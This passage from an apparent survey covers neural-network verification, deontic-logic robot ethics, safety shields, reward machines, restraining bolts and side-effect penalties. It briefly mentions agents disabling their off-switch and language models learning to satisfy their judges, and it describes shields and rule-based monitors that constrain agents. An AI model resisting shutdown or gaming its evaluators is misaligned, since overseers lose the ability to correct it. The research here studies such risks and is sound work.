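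People who proposed benchmarks sometimes worked around these limits by moving part of the specification into the network. In one benchmark, networks predict how to run an electrical grid, and the property to verify is that their predictions roughly obey the constraints of the power system. VNN-LIB could not express the sines and cosines in those constraints, so the proposers added layers that calculate how far each prediction violates them. A mistake in those layers would be a mistake in the specification, but a reader might not look for it there.

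Cordeiro and colleagues describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let users write a property once and apply it to a whole data set. Vehicle can also pass a proved property to a proof assistant, where it can form part of a proof about a larger system. The proof assistant cannot easily do all of the verification itself. Daggitt (2026), one of Vehicle's developers, warns that even writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash the proof assistant.

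VNN-LIB has improved too. Version 2.0, announced on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025, has a formal grammar and can express properties of several networks. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in that version.

### How large the verified networks are

Since 2022, the largest network in the competition has been VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for this network in 2026, but some of them allow changes to only a single pixel. The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion.

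The difference is even greater for transformers, the type of network used in language models. The competition's main transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each, which makes GPT-3 more than two million times larger. The classifiers label only about 60% of test images correctly. The proposers had reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component. Even with these changes, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of 200 images within the limit of 100 seconds each.

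Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, although it came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. It may have a better method for this problem or be unsound. The results cannot show which, because the proposers had removed images with known adversarial examples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

Exact verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. In a test of six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for one network. NeuralSAT's developers have nonetheless begun work on verifying large GPT models.

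### Compact proofs through interpretability

A different approach is to find out how a network works and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a very simple task. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a trained network, and found that the transformers assign much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention.

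Gross and colleagues then proved lower limits on accuracy over all possible inputs, instead of robustness around individual ones. The most direct proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A shorter proof uses the discovery that the order of the numbers barely matters. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about order. Still shorter proofs also use the discovery about attention and copying. These are averages over the 151 networks:

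| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small parts of the network that look like noise. Removing one such part left the average accuracy almost unchanged. But a proof has to assume that the noise combines in the most harmful way, and the worst-case error grows quickly as the network's components build on one another. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues consider this compounding noise the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

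The method also requires a formal specification, which is trivial to write for this task but not for most uses of a language model. Wu and co-authors (2024) and Jaburi and co-authors (2025) have since continued the work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations, because a correct explanation of how a network works should help researchers produce a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

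## Logical rules imposed on agents, from machine ethics to shields

A proof about a trained network has to account for every weight, so exact verifiers struggle with large networks. Some researchers avoided this difficulty by leaving the agent unchanged and adding a separate logical component to enforce a set of rules, which can be short even if the agent is large. Machine ethics researchers tried this first because they wanted robots to follow moral codes. Formal methods researchers later did much the same for learning agents, with rules written in temporal logic.

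### Deontic logic in a hospital

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, adds an operator to ordinary logic. In the standard version, OP means "it ought to be the case that P". P is forbidden if O¬P holds, and permitted if O¬P does not hold. Two of the axioms are:

O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ)

OP → ¬O¬P

The first makes Q obligatory whenever P is obligatory and P ought to imply Q. The second rules out conflicting obligations.

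In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic. They wanted proofs because a robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case. Human overseers would pick an ethical code in English, and engineers would translate it into logic, adding general facts about time and action and local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. If the automated prover could not decide whether an action was permissible, the robot would stop and wait for its overseers. Bringsjord and colleagues took no side between ethical theories, and they thought a hospital might use one theory for doses of painkillers and another for mercy killing.

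Their example has two robots working overnight in intensive care. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save money. In standard deontic logic, obligations do not belong to anyone, so the example uses a logic by John Horty that can express "robot 1 ought to see to it that P". Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots always meet their obligations, and asked which of four codes guarantees the best outcome:

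| Robot 1's obligation | Robot 2's obligation | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|
| End life support | None | No |
| End life support | Delay the drug | No |
| None | Do not delay the drug | No |
| Do not end life support | Do not delay the drug | Yes |

Nothing in the third row's code stops robot 1 from killing a patient, although the code looks humane. Finding such gaps is useful, but the researchers, not the prover, judged the killing to be wrong when they ranked the outcomes beforehand.

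### What to do after breaking a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues also described a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s mean that Jones, a surgeon, performs a lifesaving operation, and let t mean that Jones tells the patient the operation will happen.

1. Jones ought to operate: Os.
2. It ought to be that if Jones operates, Jones tells the patient: O(s → t).
3. If Jones does not operate, Jones ought not to tell the patient: ¬s → O¬t.
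4. Jones does not operate: ¬s.

All four statements could be true together, but they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. The first axiom turns statement 2 into Os → Ot, which together with statement 1 gives Ot. Statements 3 and 4 give O¬t, and by the second axiom Ot and O¬t cannot both hold.

Statement 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because somebody has broken another rule. The contradiction would be dangerous in a robot that acts on proofs, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. After one broken rule, the robot could prove that every action was permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not yet cover contrary-to-duty cases, and that robots would meet such cases because the people around them sometimes fail in their duties. Other deontic logics avoid the contradiction, and the group was trying to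 automate one.

They also mentioned that proofs in very expressive logics can take too long, and that the method is useless where people cannot formulate a code. They did not formalise Asimov's three laws, because that would have required a more expressive logic than the ones they used.

### Verified choices in an unmanned aircraft

Ronald Arkin and co-authors designed an "ethical governor" for military drones that prohibits unethical plans before the drone carries them out. Prohibition alone does not help when every available plan breaks some rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore ranked the rules in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and let a civilian drone break one when all its other options were at least as bad.

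Their agent is a belief-desire-intention program, which stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it is currently carrying out. Its normal plans follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots must obey. If no plan applies, or the current one is not working, the agent calls a separate planner to produce new ones. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

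In one scenario, the drone's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. A higher rank means a worse violation:

| Option | Risks and their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the drone (1), collision with runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to the drone (1), collision with a member of staff (3) |
| Continue | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the worst risk of each plan, so it turns left. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations of that rank each involves, and then the less serious violations. For instance, when short of fuel, it lands on an empty road instead of in a field with power lines, because both risk damaging important infrastructure but the field adds the risk of hitting objects on the ground.

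Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to verify a drone's choices in a scenario where another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require the drone to turn right, but the other aircraft matches the turn. The checker explored every order in which the drone's remaining plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the drone chose a plan that violated some concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds, and the model had only 54 states.

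The example code for the brake failure numbers the outcomes in reverse order, with damage to the drone at 4 and collision with a manned aircraft at 1. This is presumably a slip in preparing the paper, but an agent running that code would drive into the manned aircraft. Model checking could catch the error, because the engineer writes out the intended order again in the properties to be checked. The published checks cover only the head-on approach, where the numbers are in the right order.

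Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) give the fuller account in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*. They claim that the agent provably chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", an important condition. In the earlier prototype, the planners that labelled the plans were hard-coded for each scenario, and a wrong label would lead to a wrong choice without violating any verified property. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) consider a governor that gets its information from a "consequence engine", which predicts the results of each action, so the quality of the choice depends on those predictions. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, are among those who still apply model checking to obligations and prohibitions.

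### How a shield works

People wrote the plans and rules in these systems, and the agents did not learn. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. They described research on safety in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as "mostly isolated" from each other. A shield blocks or replaces an agent's action when that action could lead to a violation of a specification. Some of the same researchers had proposed shields for ordinary control systems in 2015, so the idea came directly from formal methods.

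Constructing a shield requires a safety specification, usually in LTL, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action and needs no probabilities. An algorithm uses both to build a safety game between the agent and the environment. The environment may respond in any way the abstraction allows, and the agent wins if it never leaves the permitted states.

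Suppose that a water tank must keep its level between 0 and 10. Opening the inlet valve for one step changes the level by 0 to 2, and closing it changes the level by −1 to 0. The algorithm starts with all the permitted levels. It removes any level from which every action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The states that remain are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. Here the region contains all eleven levels, because each has at least one safe action:

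| Level | After opening | After closing | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 | Opening only |
| 1 to 8 | At most 10 | At least 0 | Both |
| 9 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 9 | Closing only |
| 10 | 10 to 12 | 9 to 10 | Closing only |

The shield forbids opening at 9 and 10 and closing at 0, and leaves every other choice to the agent. The agent can then learn which of the safe choices uses the least energy.

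Solving a game has a clearer advantage when the danger lies further ahead. Suppose that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three steps, to reduce wear. Opening it could now raise the level by 6 before the agent can close it again, so the shield must forbid opening a closed valve above level 4 and, for the same reason, closing an open valve below level 3. The original example by Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre tank with this three-second rule. The game has 602 states, and the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

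A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choices and replace any unsafe action. The second arrangement works even for an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, an agent trained with such a shield may never learn to avoid dangerous actions by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

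Alshiekh and colleagues proved that if the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do, the shielded agent never violates the specification, during training or afterwards, regardless of what it has learned. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and with what has happened so far could then cause a violation.

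If the abstraction is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if opening the valve occasionally adds 3 to the level, the shield will still allow it at level 8, and the tank may overflow. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, since no strategy can be correct in an environment that nobody described. Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argued that it was unavoidable. Without some model, nobody can know which actions are dangerous in which states.

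In their experiments, computing a shield took no more than two seconds. In a driving simulation, a neural network without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In a small grid with walls and bombs, an agent given large penalties for unsafe moves instead of a shield never reached the highest score, though the shielded agent did. These environments were simple, and the researchers could describe the relevant parts exactly.

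Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) concerns environments whose inner workings are unknown. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designed shields for delayed observations and tested shields in driving simulators, where they prevented collisions with other road users. Delays make a shield more restrictive. If the tank's gauge is one step late and shows 7 just after the agent has opened the valve, the true level could already be 9. The shield must therefore forbid opening the valve again, although 7 would normally be a safe level.

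### Reward machines

The reward function can also give an agent rules. In most reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number after each step but isn't told how it was calculated. Somebody normally has to program this calculation, so Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing it as a small finite-state machine and showing it to the agent.

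The standard example, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, work through in detail, is a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and reacts to events:

- In u₀, reaching the coffee moves the machine to u₁.
- In u₁, reaching the office ends the task with a reward of 1.
- In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with a reward of 0.

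The reward for entering the office depends on whether the robot has already collected the coffee, so it cannot be a function of the robot's position alone. If the agent also observes the state of the machine, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again. The agent can also learn faster, because after each real step it can work out what reward the same step would have earned in every other state of the machine and learn from those imagined cases too. The 2018 algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy when there are few enough states to list in a table.

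A reward machine can express any rule a finite memory can track, but it cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a room. *LTL and Beyond* proposes reward machines as a common form into which software can translate reward functions written in several logical languages.

The main motive for reward machines was faster learning. A reward machine does not block any actions, so the robot may break many decorations before it learns to avoid them. As with Weld and Etzioni's constraints, someone also has to specify that the decorations are worth protecting.

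### Restraining bolts

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) used rewards to let one party impose rules on another party's agent. The name comes from a Star Wars device that restricts what a droid can do. They cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and other machine learning safety papers, and present their work as a contribution to the same effort.

One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot perceives its own position and the locations of people and objects, and learns to make deliveries. An authority wants it to serve exactly one drink and one snack to each guest, and no alcohol to minors. The robot cannot identify guests or tell their ages, but the bolt has its own sensors for this. The bolt turns the rule into an automaton, a machine that tracks how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled. It gives the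 robot the automaton's current state and an extra reward for complying.

Classical knowledge representation would require axioms connecting the robot's description of the world with the bolt's. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that the robot can learn the best policy without them, because the world itself connects the two descriptions. One step of the proof holds only if the bolt's hidden readings do not help predict what happens next, given the robot's own observations and the state of the automaton. In the party experiment, two guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat must not get alcohol. If the guests changed seats between parties, the robot could be sure of complying only by serving everyone soft drinks.

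The same bolt can control different agents. In the video game Breakout, one rule required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Two agents, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot, learned to follow this rule in different ways.

Unlike a shield, a restraining bolt does not guarantee compliance, even after training. De Giacomo and colleagues explain that an authority can write any rule, including one that is impossible to follow. To prove compliance, somebody would have to run a model checker on a model of how the agent's actions affect what the bolt observes, which is the kind of model a shield requires from the start.

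### A normative supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021 Emery Neufeld and co-authors combined deontic logic with reinforcement learning. Their normative supervisor checks a learning agent's actions against a set of norms while the agent is running. The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, which allows rules with exceptions, like "birds usually fly". A theorem prover applies the norms to a logical description of the current situation.

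They tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player normally earns points for eating ghosts at certain times. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghost, and a "vegetarian" one must not eat the blue ghost. Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors had introduced the vegan version in 2019 with an agent that learned the rule from demonstrations. The supervisor instead uses a written rule, which an engineer can read or change without collecting new demonstrations.

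*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a second version of the supervisor, with a different reasoner, and compares it with the original. The agent trained on 250 games, and the evaluation ran for 1,000 games from the same starting position. The new version uses weak constraints, which are rules that the reasoner may break for a penalty. This lets it handle Chisholm's puzzle without contradiction. Suppose Jones incurs one penalty for not operating, another for operating without telling the patient, and a third for telling the patient without operating. Once he has failed to operate, the first penalty is unavoidable, and saying nothing avoids any further penalty.

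The second version also forbids Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could run into him, because he would then eat it. He may still eat a ghost, because rules about the next move can leave him in a position where the ghosts' movements determine whether he does. A shield would look further ahead and try to keep him out of such positions, but it would need a model of how the ghosts can move, and there might be no strategy that always succeeds.

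*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) moves the supervisor into training, where it punishes the agent for each violation it finds. The agent treats compliance and the game score as separate objectives, so the method works whatever the size of the punishment. With ordinary rewards, a designer has to make the punishment large enough to outweigh the points for eating a ghost. The paper tests the method on a more complicated set of norms for a "benevolent" Pac-Man. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) continues this line of work with a complete pipeline for training agents to follow norms.

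### Who supplies the rules and the symbols

One objection to all these methods is that they require someone to write the rules and a way to translate raw observations into the symbols the rules use. For example, a robot that receives only pixels cannot apply a rule about minors unless it can first identify them in the image.

The experiments mostly avoided the translation problem:

| System | Source of the symbols |
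|---|---|
| Hospital robots | Facts written by the researchers |
| Aircraft agent | Labels from planners hard-coded for each scenario |
| Shield for the Atari game Seaquest | The internal state of the game simulator |
| Restraining bolt at the party | A simulator built from known positions |
| Pac-Man supervisor | An interface to the game program |

In Seaquest, the agent controlled a submarine and saw only images of the screen. The shield had to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and keep it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke these rules and its score did not suffer, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which would not be available on a real submarine.

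For the party robot, De Giacomo and colleagues suggested that a commercial face recognition service could supply the guests' identities and ages. Such services use neural networks, which can misjudge an age, so the rule would be only as reliable as the network. Verifying the network would again require defining what a minor looks like. Measurement errors are easier to handle because the shield can add a safety margin, and there is no comparable margin for a classifier that mistakes a child for an adult. If the tank's gauge is never wrong by more than 1, for example, the shield can also forbid opening at level 8 and closing at level 1.

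Rules are easier to supply in some fields than in others. The Rules of the Air already existed in writing, and a shield needs only the rules whose violation would be serious, because the agent can learn everything else. This corresponds to Rushby's minimum competency. Hand-written reward functions have the same weakness, since somebody has to program them too, often with symbols for events such as reaching the office. Broad moral requirements are much harder to write as rules. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a Dagstuhl seminar report by Fisher, List and colleagues, still lists putting ethics into a form that machines can implement as a challenge for philosophers.

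### Human feedback and principles in prose

Alignment researchers mostly chose methods that require neither formal rules nor hand-made symbols. In 2017 Paul Christiano and co-authors taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise even though it is difficult to write a formula for a good one. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. After about 900 comparisons, a neural network had learned a reward function good enough to train the robot. Their paper appeared two months before the one on shielding, so it was not a reaction to that work.

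Other researchers wrote principles in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a short list of principles in English. It then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and those judgements are used as feedback for further training. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues had written that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future. This was one of their reasons for translating ethical codes into logic, and language models have since removed it. Another reason, which still stands, was that formal proofs offered a way to establish trust.

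These methods address the objection about rules and symbols by having a learned system interpret both. A language model can apply a rule about minors without a definition of "minor". But it may misinterpret the rule, or learn to satisfy whoever is judging it instead, and no equivalent of the shielding theorem limits the damage. If its abstraction is correct, a shield enforces its rule even when the agent has learned entirely the wrong goal.

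The choice made sense for chatbots. Nobody has a finite model of how a conversation can develop, and many kinds of harmful answer are hard to define, so there is no safety game to solve. For a tank, a car or an aircraft, engineers can often describe both the dangerous states and the ways of reaching them. The approaches can also be combined, because a shield that corrects actions after the agent has chosen them works however the agent was trained. Language models that use software tools fall between chatbots and physical systems. Deleting a file and sending a payment are distinct actions that a program can recognise without interpreting an image or a conversation, and researchers have begun to monitor such agents with rules in LTL.

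## Side effects and the frame problem, 2016 to 2023

Side effects are the clearest test of whether machine learning safety borrowed ideas from knowledge representation or reinvented them, because Weld and Etzioni had already published definitions and an algorithm in 1994. Amodei and colleagues posed the problem again in 2016 with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but may not be able to list every other disruption, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls.

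Amodei and colleagues remarked in a footnote that avoiding side effects "seems related to the frame problem". The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged, whereas here the designer wants an economical way to state what the agent *should* leave unchanged. A planner with a complete list of each action's effects can predict that a vase will break, but the list does not specify that breaking it is undesirable.

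"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested penalising change in general, but described problems with this approach. An agent that keeps the world close to its initial state will also resist changes that other people make. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had been passive avoids this, but stopping is not always passive, for instance when a robot is carrying something heavy. Another option is to penalise empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent can control its future. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, and an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

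### Relative reachability

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this total reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to a strict rule against irreversible changes because some tasks require such changes. A strict rule would forbid making an omelette, but with a penalty, a large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs.

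An obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has lost access to. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability of ever getting from state x to state y. (A discounted version also counts the time it takes.) Then

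d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all states s and |S| is the number of states.

The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares:

- **Starting state.** A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can never restore the starting state, so it takes the sushi off the belt.
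- **Inaction since the start.** A vase on a belt will fall off and break unless the agent removes it, which earns a reward. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The comparison is with skipping only the latest action, so the agent pays for each action once and has no reason to undo a rescue. To catch delayed effects, the method also compares what would happen later if the agent did nothing from then on.

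With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. It also led the agent to push a box aside instead of into a corner, from which the agent could never retrieve it. The simpler measure failed the box test with every baseline.

The exact method compares all pairs of states, so it is feasible only in very small worlds. The experiments also used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Inaction can also be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

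### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from the fact that designers can correct a faulty reward function, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), therefore uses a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent can expect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

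Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where λ is the weight of the penalty and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary function for each state.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can preserve its ability to earn rewards by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

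Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
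| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary functions were random, and as few as five were enough. However, the agent in the last row had a perfect model of its world. A version without a model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table is better evidence about these design choices than about the difference between states and rewards.

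### One vase, two methods

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. It can take a two-step route that breaks a vase or a four-step route that avoids it. Without a penalty for side effects, the short route scores 8 and the long one 6, so the agent breaks the vase.

The vase is intact in half of all possible states, and breaking it makes those states unreachable. With the stepwise baseline and no discounting, relative reachability subtracts a penalty of 0.5β once. The short route is then worth 8 − 0.5β, which is less than 6 when β is greater than 4.

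Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint, applied to intact vases, excludes the short route regardless of the rewards or the length of the detour. If there were no other route, the agent would refuse the task. With a penalty, the agent instead weighs the damage against the extra steps. When β = 5, it takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid breaking the vase, but breaks the vase if the detour would take three.

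Unlike the constraint, which works only if somebody has thought of vases, the penalty covers any irreversible change that the model can represent, including changes nobody minds. A permanent scratch on the bottom of the box also makes half the states unreachable, so it incurs the same penalty as breaking the vase. The measure also distinguishes poorly between large and small disasters. Breaking a second vase removes only half of the remaining states, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but then people must again judge what matters.

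### Asking for permission

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), planning researchers at the University of Michigan, described the state of the world by a list of features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. The agent knows that it may change some features and must not change others. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it treats them as locked until the user gives permission. A safely-optimal policy is the best one that never changes a locked or unknown feature.

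This reverses the default in Weld and Etzioni's scheme, where the agent may change anything that no constraint protects. In the vase example, the agent takes the long route without being told anything about vases, as long as its model includes the vase.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user, so the agent first discards those that no optimal policy would change, whatever the user's answers. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and others require moving a box or opening a door. The robot need not ask about another box and door that are not on any useful path. If it may ask about only k features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best alternative question. On random grids with ten carpets, the algorithm found the best question by this standard in much less time than an exhaustive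 search. A follow-up by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), addresses how to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, while asking about as few features as possible.

### Incomplete knowledge

The Michigan work assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its actions do. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) dropped that assumption in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. They attribute these effects to incomplete models and name the qualification and ramification problems among the causes. One of their examples is an autonomous car that soaks pedestrians because its model does not treat splashing as undesirable.

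They also argue that side effects do not always mean the agent has the wrong goal. Self-driving cars in Boston, for example, stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The designers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward could startle the birds.

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' own method, the agent learns a penalty from user feedback and then reduces side effects without giving up more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. In the vase example, a slack of 2 is just enough for the agent to take the long route. Because the task comes first, they consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical effects. Weld and Etzioni had ranked dont-disturb above the goal for such cases. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds a complementary approach in which people make small changes to the agent's surroundings.

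### Side effects return to classical planning

Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith, who had helped to invent reward machines, brought the problem back to the kind of planning that Weld and Etzioni had used. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues defined three kinds of side effect:

- A **fluent side effect** is a change to a fact that the goal did not call for.
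- A **goal side effect** occurs when a plan makes it impossible for some agent to reach a goal that it could have reached before.
- A **policy side effect** occurs when an agent's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works, even if another way remains.

A fluent side effect occurs exactly when a plan violates Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint for some fact or its negation. The algorithms differ in that Weld and Etzioni's planner restored changed facts afterwards, while Klassen and colleagues search from the start for the plan with the fewest such effects.

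They also showed why counting changes is not enough. In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter oily squares, and the truck can clean only three. An ordinary plan caused 17 fluent side effects and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising fluent side effects reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Minimising goal side effects left only one blocked. To find that plan, the planner reaches the truck's goal, saves a copy of the resulting state and tries each animal's goal from there, with a penalty for each failure. Finding it took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan.

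Relative reachability and AUP protect only the agent's own abilities. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf without reducing its own abilities, even though shorter agents can then no longer reach it.

### Effects on what people believe

Knowledge representation contributed a further idea. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, considered unrequested changes to what people know or believe, drawing on older work in the field about how actions affect knowledge. When their robot finishes its task, it receives an extra reward proportional to

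E[V(h, s)],

the return that a person can expect from then on. This depends on the actual state s and on h, what the person has observed, so a false belief can lower it even when nothing is broken.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen. A robot with an ordinary reward put all the utensils and dishes in one cupboard. The person lost 7 points to extra searching, and a person who would check only one cupboard never found the dishes. A robot with the new reward put everything back where the person expected it. In another test, the floor was wet and the shortest path led over a warning sign. A robot that assumed people could see everything knocked the sign down, and the person slipped. The robot with the new reward walked around the sign.

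The researchers wrote the person's possible strategies by hand, but a real robot would have to learn them. The method also penalises a false belief only if the belief reduces the person's return. Klassen and colleagues proposed representing beliefs explicitly, as researchers in knowledge representation have long done.

### Who cited whom

Amodei and colleagues cite McCarthy and Hayes as well as Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Krakovna and colleagues mention the frame problem and cite McCarthy and Hayes, but not Weld and Etzioni. Turner and colleagues don't cite Weld and Etzioni either, and neither do the planning papers of 2018, 2020 and 2022.

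Some of these papers came close to citing Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2012 paper on MDPs with dead ends that Weld co-wrote. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite Pynadath and Tambe on teamwork, but not their reply to the call to arms. Klassen and colleagues write that incomplete objectives seem to be "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature". Weld and Etzioni had discussed that topic, which suggests that planning researchers had forgotten their own field's work.

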